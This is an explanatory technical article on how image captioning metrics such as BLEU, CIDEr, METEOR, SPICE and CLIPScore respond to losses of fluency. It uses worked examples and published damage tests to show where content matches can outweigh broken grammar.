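# Can CIDEr, CLIPScore and BLEU rise while caption fluency falls?

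## Caption scores, fluency and the question at issue

An image captioning model takes a picture and writes a short description of it, word by word. In the usual setup, described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the model learns to give high probability to captions that people wrote for the same images. What counts as a good caption depends on its purpose. A blind reader needs a description that stands in for the photograph, while a newspaper caption adds something to a photograph the reader can already see. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* that most captioning research aims at descriptions that replace the image, often without saying so.

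The standard dataset is COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, paid online workers to describe the photographs and gathered just over a million captions. The workers had to cover all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details, avoid opening with "There is" and write at least eight words. Most images have about five of these human captions, but 5,000 test images have forty. Researchers compare a machine's caption, called the candidate, with these human captions, called references. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, sampled one human caption for each of 500 images and thought 13% of the captions so poor that they drew replacements. They suspected that some workers had padded their sentences with words like "very nice" to reach the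 minimum length.

In the early 2010s researchers mostly evaluated captions by asking people to judge them. According to the survey *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016), raters typically agreed or disagreed with statements that the description was accurate, that it was relevant and that it was grammatically correct. In that survey's table of systems, seven of the nine papers from 2011 to 2013 used human raters, but only about a quarter of those from 2015 did. Cost was the main reason for the decline. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, called human studies "expensive, hard to reproduce, and slow to evaluate". The organizers of the 2015 COCO captioning challenge needed 255,000 human judgments to compare 17 sets of captions, whereas a single consumer graphics card can compute CLIPScore, a newer automatic score, for about 4,000 captions a minute. Automatic scores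 also made it practical to train captioning models with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward, a number to increase, for every caption the model tries out. Human raters can't score captions fast enough for this.

By 2024, human evaluation of captions was in decline. Berger and colleagues found 71 different automatic measures in 314 captioning papers, but the vast majority of papers relied on just five (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE). As researchers used human raters less, they also largely stopped assessing grammar separately. Chen and colleagues had warned early on that human tests, including tests of whether captions are grammatical, were essential to tell real improvement from overfitting to a metric. But raters in the 2015 challenge answered five questions about overall quality, correctness, detail and likeness to a human description, and none about grammar alone.

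### Five ways for a caption to fail

A photograph shows a brown dog standing on a beach with a red ball in its mouth, and nothing else of note. A good caption would be "A brown dog stands on a beach with a red ball in its mouth." Each caption below has one fault.

| Property that fails | Caption | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | A brown dog stand on beach with red ball in its mouth. | Wrong verb form and missing articles, though the meaning is all there. |
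| Fluency | On a beach a dog that is brown stands with, in its mouth, a ball that is red. | The grammar holds, but nobody writes like this. |
| Detail | A dog is standing outdoors. | True and well written, but the beach, the ball and the colours are missing. |
| Semantic alignment | A brown dog stands on a beach with a red ball in its mouth, next to two children. | There are no children in the photograph. |
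| Lexical diversity | A brown dog standing on a beach with a red ball in its mouth. | None, until one sees the captioner's other work: "A man standing on a street with a bag in his hand", "A woman standing in a kitchen with a cup in her hand". |

Fluency is how far a caption reads as natural, complete, grammatical language, whether or not it is true of the image. Grammatical errors reduce fluency, as in the first caption in the table, and so do repetition and unfinished sentences. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a language model read the caption without the image and mark five faults: grammatical error, repetition, incoherence, truncation and unnatural phrasing. The standard is looser than for ordinary prose, and a missing main verb is normal in a caption. The instructions for Flickr8K, an older dataset, allowed incomplete sentences such as "White dog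 wearing a red hat", and one of COCO's human captions is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building".

Semantic alignment is how well the caption's content matches the image, and detail is how much of the image's content the caption states correctly. Kasai and colleagues rate two similar qualities, precision and recall, from 1 to 5. In their extreme example, the caption "there is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall.

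Lexical diversity, by contrast, is a property of a set of captions rather than of a single caption. The 2016 survey cites one strong early system for which only 47% of the generated descriptions were unique. A captioner with low diversity may still write good English every time, and one that starts adding odd words to its sentences will score higher on diversity while its fluency gets worse.

One number could stand for all of these properties only if they tended to rise and fall together. They roughly do in machine translation, where one study found a correlation of 0.69 between human ratings of fluency and of faithfulness to the original. For captioning, *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of only 0.41 between ratings of correctness and of thoroughness, so even two measures of content are only loosely related.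 Those ratings did not include fluency, so they don't show how closely fluency follows content.

### Two families of scores

Reference-based scores compare the candidate with the reference captions without using the image. BLEU measures the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of one to four words) that also occur in the references. CIDEr also compares n-grams but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so a match on "red ball" counts more than a match on "on a". ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both captions. METEOR matches individual words, counting synonyms as matches. SPICE breaks each caption into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then compares those.

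Overlap in wording is a rough guide to overlap in meaning. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) cites two COCO captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". They describe different pictures, but n-gram metrics score them as similar because they share a run of five words. Two other captions, about a metal pot of diced veggies and a pan of chopped vegetables, describe the same picture but have no words in common.

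Reference-free scores use only the candidate caption and the image. The best known is CLIPScore (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021). It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to turn images and texts into vectors, with matching pairs close together. The closer the candidate's vector is to the image's, the higher the score. PAC-S works the same way but uses a version of CLIP trained further on cleaner captions.

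The literature disagrees on whether any of these scores measures fluency. *From Pixels to Prompts* lists BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE as ways to evaluate "fluency, relevance, and completeness". Vedantam and colleagues thought that CIDEr captures grammaticality "inherently", since a sentence close to what most people wrote should share their grammar, and they included longer n-grams partly for that purpose. But Anderson and colleagues wrote that SPICE neglects fluency just as the n-gram scores do, and that all of them assume well-formed captions. They advised adding a separate measure of fluency if that assumption fails.

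Some recent projects assess fluency explicitly. For captions of video with sound, *AVI-Bench* (2026) uses FENSE, which multiplies similarity to the references by a penalty for probable fluency errors. *You Only Look Multiple Times* (2026) has a language model rate the fluency of video captions from 1 (a list of words or broken fragments) to 5 (natural sentences), and uses the rating to gate a training reward. The judge in *RubiCap* (2026) scores clarity, which includes grammar, separately from accuracy, completeness and hallucination. These choices suggest caution among people who build captioners, but they don't establish how CIDEr, CLIPScore and BLEU behave.

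### How a score can rise while fluency falls

The simplest case is a score that is insensitive to fluency, meaning that fluency has little or no effect on it. Anderson and colleagues conceded that a captioner might game SPICE by producing only objects, attributes and relations while neglecting grammar and syntax. With an insensitive score, fluency can fall to any degree and the score will still change only with the content.

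In the case of outweighing, the metric penalizes a loss of fluency, but other changes in the caption raise the score by more. For example, suppose a change in the model breaks a caption's grammar, which lowers the score by 5 points, but also leads the model to name two more objects correctly, which adds 8. The score rises by 3. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, proposed that a mixture of insensitivity and outweighing explains why CIDEr and CLIPScore at first rose in a captioner they trained repeatedly on its own captions.

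Averaging can hide a loss of fluency without either of these. Published scores nearly always describe thousands of captions. CLIPScore for a dataset is the mean over its captions, and BLEU pools the n-gram counts of all captions before dividing. If 100 of 1,000 captions turn into fragments and lose 0.10 of CLIPScore each, while the other 900 gain 0.02 each, the mean rises by 0.008 even though CLIPScore correctly fell for every damaged caption.

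FENSE shows why it helps to distinguish between better content outweighing an error within a caption and scores being averaged across captions. A caption that certainly contains a fluency error keeps only a tenth of its similarity score, so better content can hardly ever make up for the error. But *AVI-Bench* reports the mean over all captions, which can still rise while a minority of captions become much less fluent. Human ratings have the same weakness. Kasai and colleagues deducted 0.1 points for a small slip and 0.5 or more for a broken sentence, and the average deduction was 0.01. Small slips in one caption in ten would produce that average, as would 0.5-point deductions for broken sentences in one caption in fifty.

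### What the evidence can establish

Some questions can be answered from the formulas alone, without an experiment. A property of a caption that does not enter the calculation cannot change the score. A formula also shows which trade-offs of grammar for content are possible, but not whether real captioners ever make them. The CLIPScore formula is much less informative, because nearly everything of interest happens inside CLIP.

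Deliberately damaging a sentence is a direct way to test a score's sensitivity. Sai and colleagues damage one property of a good sentence and leave the rest unchanged, for example by turning "We play badminton every evening" into "We badminton every evening play". They then check whether the score falls, and whether it falls as much as human ratings would. González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, likewise scored artificial captions of several quality levels on COCO. Because the content stays fixed, tests like these can distinguish a score that is insensitive to fluency from one in which better content outweighs a loss of fluency. However, the damage may be unrealistic, since a captioner may never shuffle its words and may make mistakes that nobody thought to test.

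Human ratings cover the mistakes that captioners make. They can show whether a score matches readers' judgments of fluency, but only if the captions differ in fluency. When almost every caption in a study reads well, a correlation near zero is weak evidence of how the metric would score captions that read badly.

Training a captioner to raise a score is a harsher test, because the training process searches for whatever the score rewards, including captions that no researcher would have thought of. If the score rises and readers find the text worse, then score and quality can diverge in practice as well as in theory. Researchers still have to check that the reward caused the damage and not some other feature of the training. In recursive fine-tuning, where a model is repeatedly trained on its own captions, nobody is trying to raise the score. The results can show that two scores diverged,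 but attributing this to fluency requires a separate measure of fluency.

Each score has to be considered separately, because the same change in a model's writing can leave one score almost unchanged, sharply lower another and raise a third. In *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 caption the COCO test images twice, first briefly and then at whatever length its default prompt produced. The average caption grew from 14.5 words to 49.5. BLEU (in its usual four-word version) rose slightly from 8.1 to 8.3, CIDEr fell from 69.6 to 0.3, and CLIPScore rose from 0.785 to 0.813. Sarto and colleagues did not measure fluency, so their results are not evidence that the longer captions read worse.

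A rise in a score is also meaningful only if the scoring method, including the number of reference captions, stays the same. When Chen and colleagues scored new human captions, four-word BLEU was 0.217 against five references per image and 0.471 against forty.

With the references and scoring code held fixed, the question for BLEU is whether a caption can match more word sequences in the references while becoming less fluent. For CIDEr, it is whether matches on rare, informative words can offset the grammatical errors around them. For CLIPScore, which uses no reference captions, it is whether broken English moves the caption's vector away from the image's at all and, if so, how much extra content would offset that.

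## What the formulas reward and ignore

Suppose a photograph shows a man riding a zebra through snow, and its only reference caption is "a man is riding a zebra in the snow". One captioner writes "a man is riding a horse in the field", which is fluent but gets the animal and the setting wrong. Another writes "zebra the riding snow a in man a is", which scrambles the reference's words into gibberish. All three captions have nine words, so any difference in their scores isn't due to length. A metric that ranks the gibberish above the horse caption gives more weight to content than to fluency in this case.

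The COCO evaluation server, which Chen and colleagues built so that everyone would use the same scoring code, strips punctuation from candidate and reference captions before scoring them. A missing comma therefore can't change BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L or CIDEr-D on that server.

### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed BLEU at IBM for machine translation. It computes n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, separately for each n from 1 to 4. A limit called clipping gives a word credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. In their example, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". Every word in the candidate occurs in the reference, but "the" occurs there only twice, so clipping lowers the single-word precision from 7/7 to 2/7.

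BLEU-4, the usual version, is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a penalty for short output:

BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU has a brevity penalty because a two-word output such as "of the" could have perfect precision. The penalty is 1 if the total length of the candidates, c, is greater than r, the total length of the references closest to them in length. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c). For captions that average seven words against references of ten, the penalty is 0.65.

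The two zebra candidates have these precisions:

| N-gram length | Horse caption | Scrambled caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 0/8 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 0/7 |
| 4 | 2/6 | 0/6 |

The product for the horse caption is 0.069, and its fourth root is 0.51. The brevity penalty is 1, so BLEU-4 is also 0.51. The scrambled caption matches all nine single words but no pair of neighbouring words, which makes the product zero. Its BLEU-4 is therefore 0, unless the software uses smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers.

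This is roughly what Papineni and colleagues intended. They wrote that single-word matches reflect whether a translation has the right content, while "the longer n-gram matches account for fluency". But the choice of average makes a big difference. An arithmetic mean of the same precisions would be 0.54 for the horse caption and 0.25 for the gibberish. Papineni and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because precision falls steeply as n grows, so single-word matches would dominate an arithmetic mean. They also found that the geometric mean agreed slightly better with human judgments.

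Papineni et al. (2002) knew that a single zero precision makes the geometric mean zero, but expected this almost never to happen in a reasonably large test set. BLEU adds up the matches for all the captions before it divides. If the two zebra candidates were the whole test set, the pooled precisions would be 16/18, 5/16, 3/14 and 2/12, and BLEU-4 would be 0.32, so the gibberish would lower the set's score without bringing it to zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that these zeros can make single-sentence BLEU scores meaningless, and reported that a version with an arithmetic mean correlated better with human judgments of sentences.

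BLEU is also indifferent to where in the caption an n-gram occurs and which reference it comes from. Add a second reference, "a zebra in the snow with a man on its back", and consider this candidate:

"a man is riding a zebra in the snow with a man on its back"

The candidate now describes a man riding a zebra that has a man on its back. But every run of three or four words appears in at least one of the two references, and clipping removes credit only for the extra "a", "man" and "a man", so BLEU-4 is 0.95. Adding references makes the score fairer to captions with unusual wording, but it also gives a captioner more fragments to assemble into a bad sentence.

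### CIDEr and CIDEr-D

CIDEr uses the same n-grams but weights each one by TF-IDF, which multiplies its frequency in the caption (term frequency) by a measure of its rarity (inverse document frequency). To measure rarity, CIDEr divides the number of images in the dataset by the number whose references contain the n-gram, then takes the logarithm. An n-gram found in the references of every image therefore has a weight of zero.

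For each n, the weights form one vector for the candidate and one for each reference. CIDEr takes the cosine between the candidate's vector and each reference's, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they have no n-gram in common. It averages the cosines over the references and then takes the arithmetic mean over n = 1 to 4. CIDEr-D, the commonly used version, multiplies the result by 10.

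For the zebra example, suppose any n-gram containing "zebra", "snow", "horse" or "field" has a weight of 3, as it would if it appeared in the reference captions of one image in twenty. The single words "a", "is", "in" and "the" have a weight of 0, and all other n-grams have a weight of 1.

For single words, the reference vector has the entries man 1, riding 1, zebra 3 and snow 3. Its squared length is 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20. The horse caption's vector has the same length, but the two captions share only "man" and "riding", which contribute 1 + 1 = 2. The cosine is 2/20. The rest of the calculation goes the same way:

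| N-gram length | Horse caption | Scrambled caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/20 = 0.100 | 20/20 = 1 |
| 2 | 5/32 = 0.156 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/39 = 0.077 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/38 = 0.053 | 0 |
| Mean × 10 | 0.96 | 2.5 |

The scrambled reference scores more than twice as high as the other caption. It contains the words that distinguish this photograph from others, and because CIDEr takes an arithmetic mean across phrase lengths, it keeps the credit for those words even though it earns none for longer phrases. Correct rare words can therefore outweigh a total loss of grammar in CIDEr. But word order still affects the score substantially, since the reference would score 10 in its original order and scrambling it removes three quarters of that.

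The formula allows the scrambled caption to win but doesn't guarantee it, because the result depends on the weights. The scrambled caption scores 2.5 under any weights, since its single words match perfectly and nothing else matches. The horse caption's score depends heavily on the weights. It would be 4.7 if the rare n-grams weighed only 1, and it drops below 2.5 once they weigh more than about 1.7. The simple weights also favor the scrambled caption in one respect. In a real dataset, a sequence like "man is riding a" is fairly rare itself, so the horse caption would earn more for matching it. If all sequences of two or more words had equal weight, the horse caption would score 3.7 and win.

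Scrambling a caption that perfectly matches the reference, so that only the single words still match, removes three quarters of its score. Human captions fall far short of a perfect match. When Chen and colleagues scored one human caption per image against five others, the average CIDEr-D was 0.854 out of 10 (85.4 in the many papers that multiply CIDEr by 100). A hypothetical caption that scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 for n = 1 to 4 averages 0.9. Scrambling it the same way leaves 0.5, a loss of 44%. The fewer long matches a caption has, the less it can lose from bad grammar. Damage tests like those of González-Chávez and colleagues are needed to measure how much real captions lose.

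*Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the claim that CIDEr "intrinsically captures the concepts of grammar", along with importance, accuracy and salience. This is true only in that sequences of two to four words carry some grammatical information. CIDEr has no separate term for grammar, so good vocabulary can make up for bad syntax in the score.

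Vedantam and colleagues anticipated that people would train captioners to exploit their score, and made changes in CIDEr-D to prevent this. The original CIDEr reduces words to their stems, so "fishing" and "fished" both count as "fish". CIDEr-D leaves words as they are, to reward the correct form. The caption "a man is ride a zebra in the snow" would match the reference perfectly with stemming, but scores 7.7 out of 10 without it, using the weights above.

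"CIDEr: Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation" reports that the original score sometimes rose when a long sentence repeated words the captioner was confident about. A cosine depends only on the direction of a vector, so repeating everything three times leaves it unchanged. The paper's revised metric, CIDEr-D, penalizes differences in length by multiplying the score by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in words between candidate and reference. A difference of two words lowers the score by 5%, six words by 39% and twelve words by 86%.

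A captioner could still repeat its best words until it reached the right length, so CIDEr-D also clips the counts. Without clipping, a nine-word caption that alternates "zebra" and "snow" has a single-word cosine of 0.94 and scores 2.4 on the ten-point scale, well ahead of the horse caption. Clipping lowers its score to 0.52, behind the horse caption's 0.96. Repetition lowers the score because the extra copies earn no credit but lengthen the candidate's vector.

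These defences work against crude repetition but not against the scrambled zebra caption, which has the right length and repeats nothing too often. The length penalty may even cause some repetition. *CIDEr-R* (2021) argues that models learn to repeat words because the penalty forces them to match the length of the references. Repetition can raise the score despite the clipping. A caption eight words too short keeps only 41% of its score, and padding it with common words like "a" and "the" restores the length while adding almost nothing to the single-word vector. The paper proposes a replacement that scales the length penalty to the length of the reference, so that long references allow larger differences, and adds a separate penalty for repetition.

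### METEOR and ROUGE-L

Banerjee and Lavie thought BLEU's long n-grams measured grammar too indirectly, and they gave METEOR an explicit term for word order. METEOR first pairs individual words in the candidate and the reference, including synonyms and words with the same stem. It then calculates precision P (the matched share of the candidate) and recall R (the matched share of the reference) and combines them as 10PR/(R + 9P), which gives most of the weight to recall.

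The word-order penalty depends on how many chunks the matched words form, where a chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. The original penalty is 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³. In the horse caption, seven words match, in two chunks ("a man is riding a" and "in the"). Precision and recall are both 7/9 and the penalty is only 0.01, so the score is 0.77. In the scrambled caption, all nine words match, but each is its own chunk, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 and the score is 0.50. The original METEOR therefore scores the fluent caption higher.

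A later version reverses this. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes METEOR 1.5, which weights content words three times as heavily as function words in English and takes its parameters from human judgments of translations. Its penalty for English is 0.6 × (chunks/matches)^0.2. The small exponent makes the penalty large even for captions with little fragmentation. If "man", "riding", "horse" and "field" are the content words, the horse caption has a weighted match of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.47, so it scores 0.34. The scrambled caption has a perfect match and a penalty of 0.60, so it scores 0.40.

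So the same score ranks the same two captions in opposite orders under two sets of parameters. When Denkowski and Lavie tuned a single set of parameters on judgments from eight translation directions, the resulting parameters gave more weight to word choice than to word order. That may fairly reflect what people care about in a translation, but the translation systems probably produced few sentences as broken as the zebra gibberish, so the judgments provided little basis for penalising them.

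ROUGE-L was developed to evaluate text summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the candidate and the reference, even if other words come between them (Lin, 2004, *ROUGE*). Recall is the length of this series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the candidate. The COCO server combines the two, with somewhat more weight on recall.

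The horse caption shares seven words out of nine with the reference in the same order, "a man is riding a in the", and scores 0.78. The scrambled caption shares at most three words in order, such as "zebra the snow", and scores 0.33. ROUGE-L therefore penalizes scrambling heavily, but it gives no extra credit for adjacent words and ignores every matching sequence except the longest. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates "the gunman kill police" and "the gunman police killed" both score 0.5. The second candidate scores no higher because ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both.

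### SPICE

SPICE uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to turn each caption into a list of facts. In Anderson and colleagues' example, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six facts: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of it. SPICE pools the facts from all the references and calculates precision P and recall R for the candidate's facts. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

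SPICE counts two facts as matching if their words have the same dictionary form or are synonyms, so a wrong verb ending doesn't lower the score as long as the parser can still extract the fact. A partly correct fact gets no credit. SPICE also doesn't represent several objects of the same class separately, so naming the man three times adds no new object and doesn't necessarily lower the score.

Suppose the parser finds five facts in the zebra reference: a man, a zebra, snow, the man riding the zebra, and the zebra being in the snow. The horse caption also yields five facts, but only "man" matches, so precision, recall and SPICE are all 0.2. A parser can hardly find the right relations in the gibberish, but Anderson and colleagues added a rule that makes every noun an object even if it has no relations. If the parser recovers exactly the three nouns, precision is 3/3, recall is 3/5 and SPICE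 is 0.75.

The parser that SPICE relies on can make unpredictable mistakes. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (Kilickaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2016) shows a caption for which the parser took "swimming" to be an object and "dog" to be its attribute. Bad grammar can therefore lower a caption's SPICE score by confusing the parser, but the size of the drop depends on the parser's mistakes and has no fixed relation to how bad the sentence sounds.

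### CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore

The formula for CLIPScore is the shortest of all. With the cosine taken between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" before each caption because this slightly improved agreement with human judgments. They never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1, but it also makes differences in CLIPScore 2.5 times as large as the differences in cosine. For example, the rise in CLIPScore for LLaVA-1.5's longer captions corresponds to a rise of only 0.011 in the average cosine.

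CLIPScore has no n-gram count, length penalty or clipping. Synonyms don't lower the score if CLIP gives them similar vectors, and a correct detail can raise it even if no human caption mentions that detail. In both ways CLIPScore avoids the main weakness of BLEU and CIDEr. But the formula also has no term for grammar, so it doesn't prevent a broken sentence from scoring as well as a good one.

CLIPScore can respond to word order because CLIP's text model receives the words in sequence, so scrambling them can move the caption's vector. The formula does not determine how far the vector moves or whether it moves away from the image. That depends on what CLIP learned. In training, CLIP had to distinguish an image's own caption from the captions of other images. Those captions usually differ in their nouns, so a model can often reject the wrong ones without using grammar. This is a reason to expect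 a weak response to word order, but only audits of CLIP can measure it.

RefCLIPScore also uses the reference captions. It takes the cosine between the candidate's vector and that of the most similar reference, then computes the harmonic mean of this cosine and CLIPScore. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a caption needs to be close to both the image and a reference to score well. With a CLIPScore of 0.6 and a reference cosine of 0.9, for example, the harmonic mean is 0.72, whereas the arithmetic mean is 0.75. Although people wrote the references, a grammatical error that leaves the candidate's vector unchanged doesn't change RefCLIPScore, because the reference cosine and CLIPScore both use that vector.

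### Small faults and fluent rewrites

A working captioner is unlikely to write anything like "zebra the riding snow a in man a is". A more realistic fault is a caption that doesn't end properly, such as "a man is riding a zebra in the snow in the". Two good captions of the same photograph are "in the snow a man is riding a zebra" and "a zebra carries a man through the deep snow". The table gives their scores against the original reference, with the same weights as before and no smoothing.

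| Caption | Quality | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man is riding a zebra in the snow in the | Correct but unfinished | 0.79 | 8.3 | 0.92 |
| in the snow a man is riding a zebra | Correct and fluent | 0.75 | 6.4 | 0.67 |
| a zebra carries a man through the deep snow | Correct and fluent | 0 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| a man is riding a horse in the field | Fluent but wrong | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
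| zebra the riding snow a in man a is | Right words, no grammar | 0 | 2.5 | 0.33 |

The unfinished caption has the highest score in every column. It contains the whole reference, so it matches every n-gram in it, and the two extra words only lower the precision. BLEU's precisions for 1- to 4-grams are 9/11, 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8. The corresponding cosines in CIDEr-D are 1, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82, and the length penalty reduces the score by another 5%.

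BLEU can therefore rise while fluency falls, at least in principle. If a captioner switches from the fluent horse caption to the unfinished zebra caption, its BLEU-4 rises from 0.51 to 0.79 even though its writing has become less fluent. BLEU drops sharply when errors break up all the long n-grams. An error in one place, especially at the end, leaves most of them intact, and better content elsewhere can easily make up for it.

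The two fluent rewrites lose points even though they read well. Moving "in the snow" to the front creates new word sequences where the phrases join, which lowers BLEU-4 by a quarter. The sentence about the zebra carrying the man shares no run of three words with the reference, so its BLEU-4 is 0, the same as for the gibberish. CIDEr-D separates those two captions by only half a point out of ten. The word "deep" may well be correct, but it still counts against the caption because the reference doesn't contain it.

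Kilickaya and colleagues ran real scoring software on rewrites of this kind. Their reference described a man in a red life jacket sitting in a canoe on a lake. They started from a similar caption, "a man wearing a life jacket is in a small boat on a lake", and then altered it:

| Version of the caption | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting caption | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 2.19 | 0.40 |
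| "guy" for "man", "vest" for "jacket" | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| "at sunset" added at the end | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.01 | 0.36 |
| "in a small boat on a lake" moved to the front | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.40 |

Every version is grammatical, but substituting two synonyms lowered CIDEr by 70% and BLEU by more than half, even though Kilickaya and colleagues used a smoothed BLEU that can't fall to zero so easily. METEOR and SPICE fell too, although they are supposed to recognize synonyms. Kilickaya and colleagues suspected that SPICE fell to zero because of a parsing error or a failure to match the synonyms. Moving the phrase to the front lowered CIDEr by 40% and left SPICE unchanged, as expected of a score that compares facts. One caption isn't enough to tell how large these effects are on average, but they aren't limited to the invented zebra weights.

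### Why BLEU-4 can collapse while the other scores hold

BLEU-4 multiplies its precisions, so the weakest one strongly affects the score. If the four-word precision falls to a sixteenth of its former value, BLEU-4 halves even if the other three precisions stay the same. If CIDEr's four-word component falls to zero, the score drops only by that component's contribution, which is usually the smallest of the four.

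If the earlier invented caption's CIDEr-D components of 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 were averages for a whole test set, CIDEr-D would be 0.90. If the captioner then began to write loose strings of well-chosen words, the single-word component might rise to 3.0 while the others fell to 0.7, 0.1 and 0. CIDEr-D would rise to 0.95, but BLEU-4 would fall to zero because no four-word sequence would match. CLIPScore doesn't use n-grams, so it could stay level or rise as long as the words still suited the image and CLIP responded weakly to the missing grammar.

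A captioner that was becoming less grammatical would therefore show a collapse in BLEU-4 next to a steady CIDEr or CLIPScore, but so could one that had only changed its style. Papineni and colleagues pointed out that a system which writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" loses heavily on long n-grams if all the references have "economy of East Asia". They expected such effects to cancel out when comparing systems, given references from several human translators with different styles. The effects are less likely to cancel out when one captioner changes its style and the references stay the same. Shorter captions lower BLEU through the brevity penalty, and a new vocabulary lowers it through all four n-gram precisions, even if the captions are just as fluent.

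Length can also produce the reverse pattern. On LLaVA-1.5's long captions, CIDEr fell almost to zero while BLEU-4 held up. CIDEr-D's length penalty probably explains most of this. If a caption is 35 words longer than its reference, the penalty cuts the score to less than one ten-millionth of its original value. BLEU has no separate penalty for excess length.

Checking BLEU's four precisions separately helps narrow down why a score fell. New vocabulary lowers single-word precision as well as the longer ones. For the caption about the zebra carrying the man, single-word precision is 6/9. Scrambling the words leaves single-word precision at 9/9 but sharply lowers the other three. Moving "in the snow" to the front also leaves it at 9/9 and lowers the others, even though that caption is good English. When single-word precision holds and four-word precision falls, the word order or phrasing has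 changed, but someone has to read the captions or run a separate fluency test to tell whether the change made them worse.

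## Tests that damage human captions and score them against references

Tests that damage real human captions measure how far their scores actually fall, whereas the zebra calculations show what the formulas allow. In COCO, one of an image's human captions can be the candidate while the others serve as references.

### Replacing and shuffling words

González-Chávez and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on 5,000 COCO images. In the replacing test, they swapped 25% or 50% of a caption's words for random words from a list of 1,039. At the worst level, they replaced the whole caption with an intact human caption of a different image. In the shuffling test, they kept every word but changed the order of 25%, 50% or all of them. Counting the undamaged original, each test had four versions of every caption, or 20,000 captions per test.

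They then sorted all 20,000 by score and compared the result with the known order of damage using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. In practice the maximum is about 0.94, because even if a metric separates the four levels perfectly, its ordering of the 5,000 captions within each level is arbitrary.

| Score | Replacing | Shuffling |
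|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.641 | 0.027 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.556 | 0.380 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.129 | 0.135 |
| SacreBLEU | 0.561 | 0.474 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.571 | 0.171 |
| CIDEr | 0.708 | 0.123 |
| SPICE | 0.662 | 0.231 |
| CLIPScore | 0.774 | 0.226 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.806 | 0.280 |
| BERTScore | 0.557 | 0.710 |

BLEU-1 counts only single words, so shuffling can't change it. Its 0.027 presumably comes from how the sorting handled ties, and differences of that size between other scores mean little.

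BLEU-4 does badly on both tests, even though it depends heavily on four-word sequences. This is probably because many intact captions already score close to zero, so damage can hardly lower their scores. One of the paper's examples, "A baseball player is swinging his bat to hit the ball", describes its image well but has a BLEU-4 of 0.000003. SacreBLEU, a standardized version of BLEU that smooths zero counts, gives the same caption 0.166, and its correlation on the shuffling test is more than three times as high as BLEU-4's.

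CLIPScore and BERTScore differ most. CLIPScore is among the best metrics at detecting replaced words but does poorly on shuffled words. BERTScore has by far the highest correlation for shuffled words and a middling one for replaced words.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed a reference-based score that compares word vectors from a language model such as BERT. It matches each candidate word to the most similar reference word and averages the similarities to get precision P. Matching each reference word to the most similar candidate word and averaging gives recall R, and the score is 2PR/(P + R).

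This formula has no term for word order. If a word always had the same vector, "zebra the riding snow a in man a is" would get a perfect score, since all its words appear in the reference. But BERT's vector for a word depends on the words around it. "Riding" gets one vector between "is" and "a" and a different one between "the" and "snow", so scrambling the caption lowers the similarities. Sensitivity to word order was part of the motivation for BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that BLEU only mildly penalizes "B because A" in place of "A because B" if A and B are long phrases, because most n-grams stay the same.

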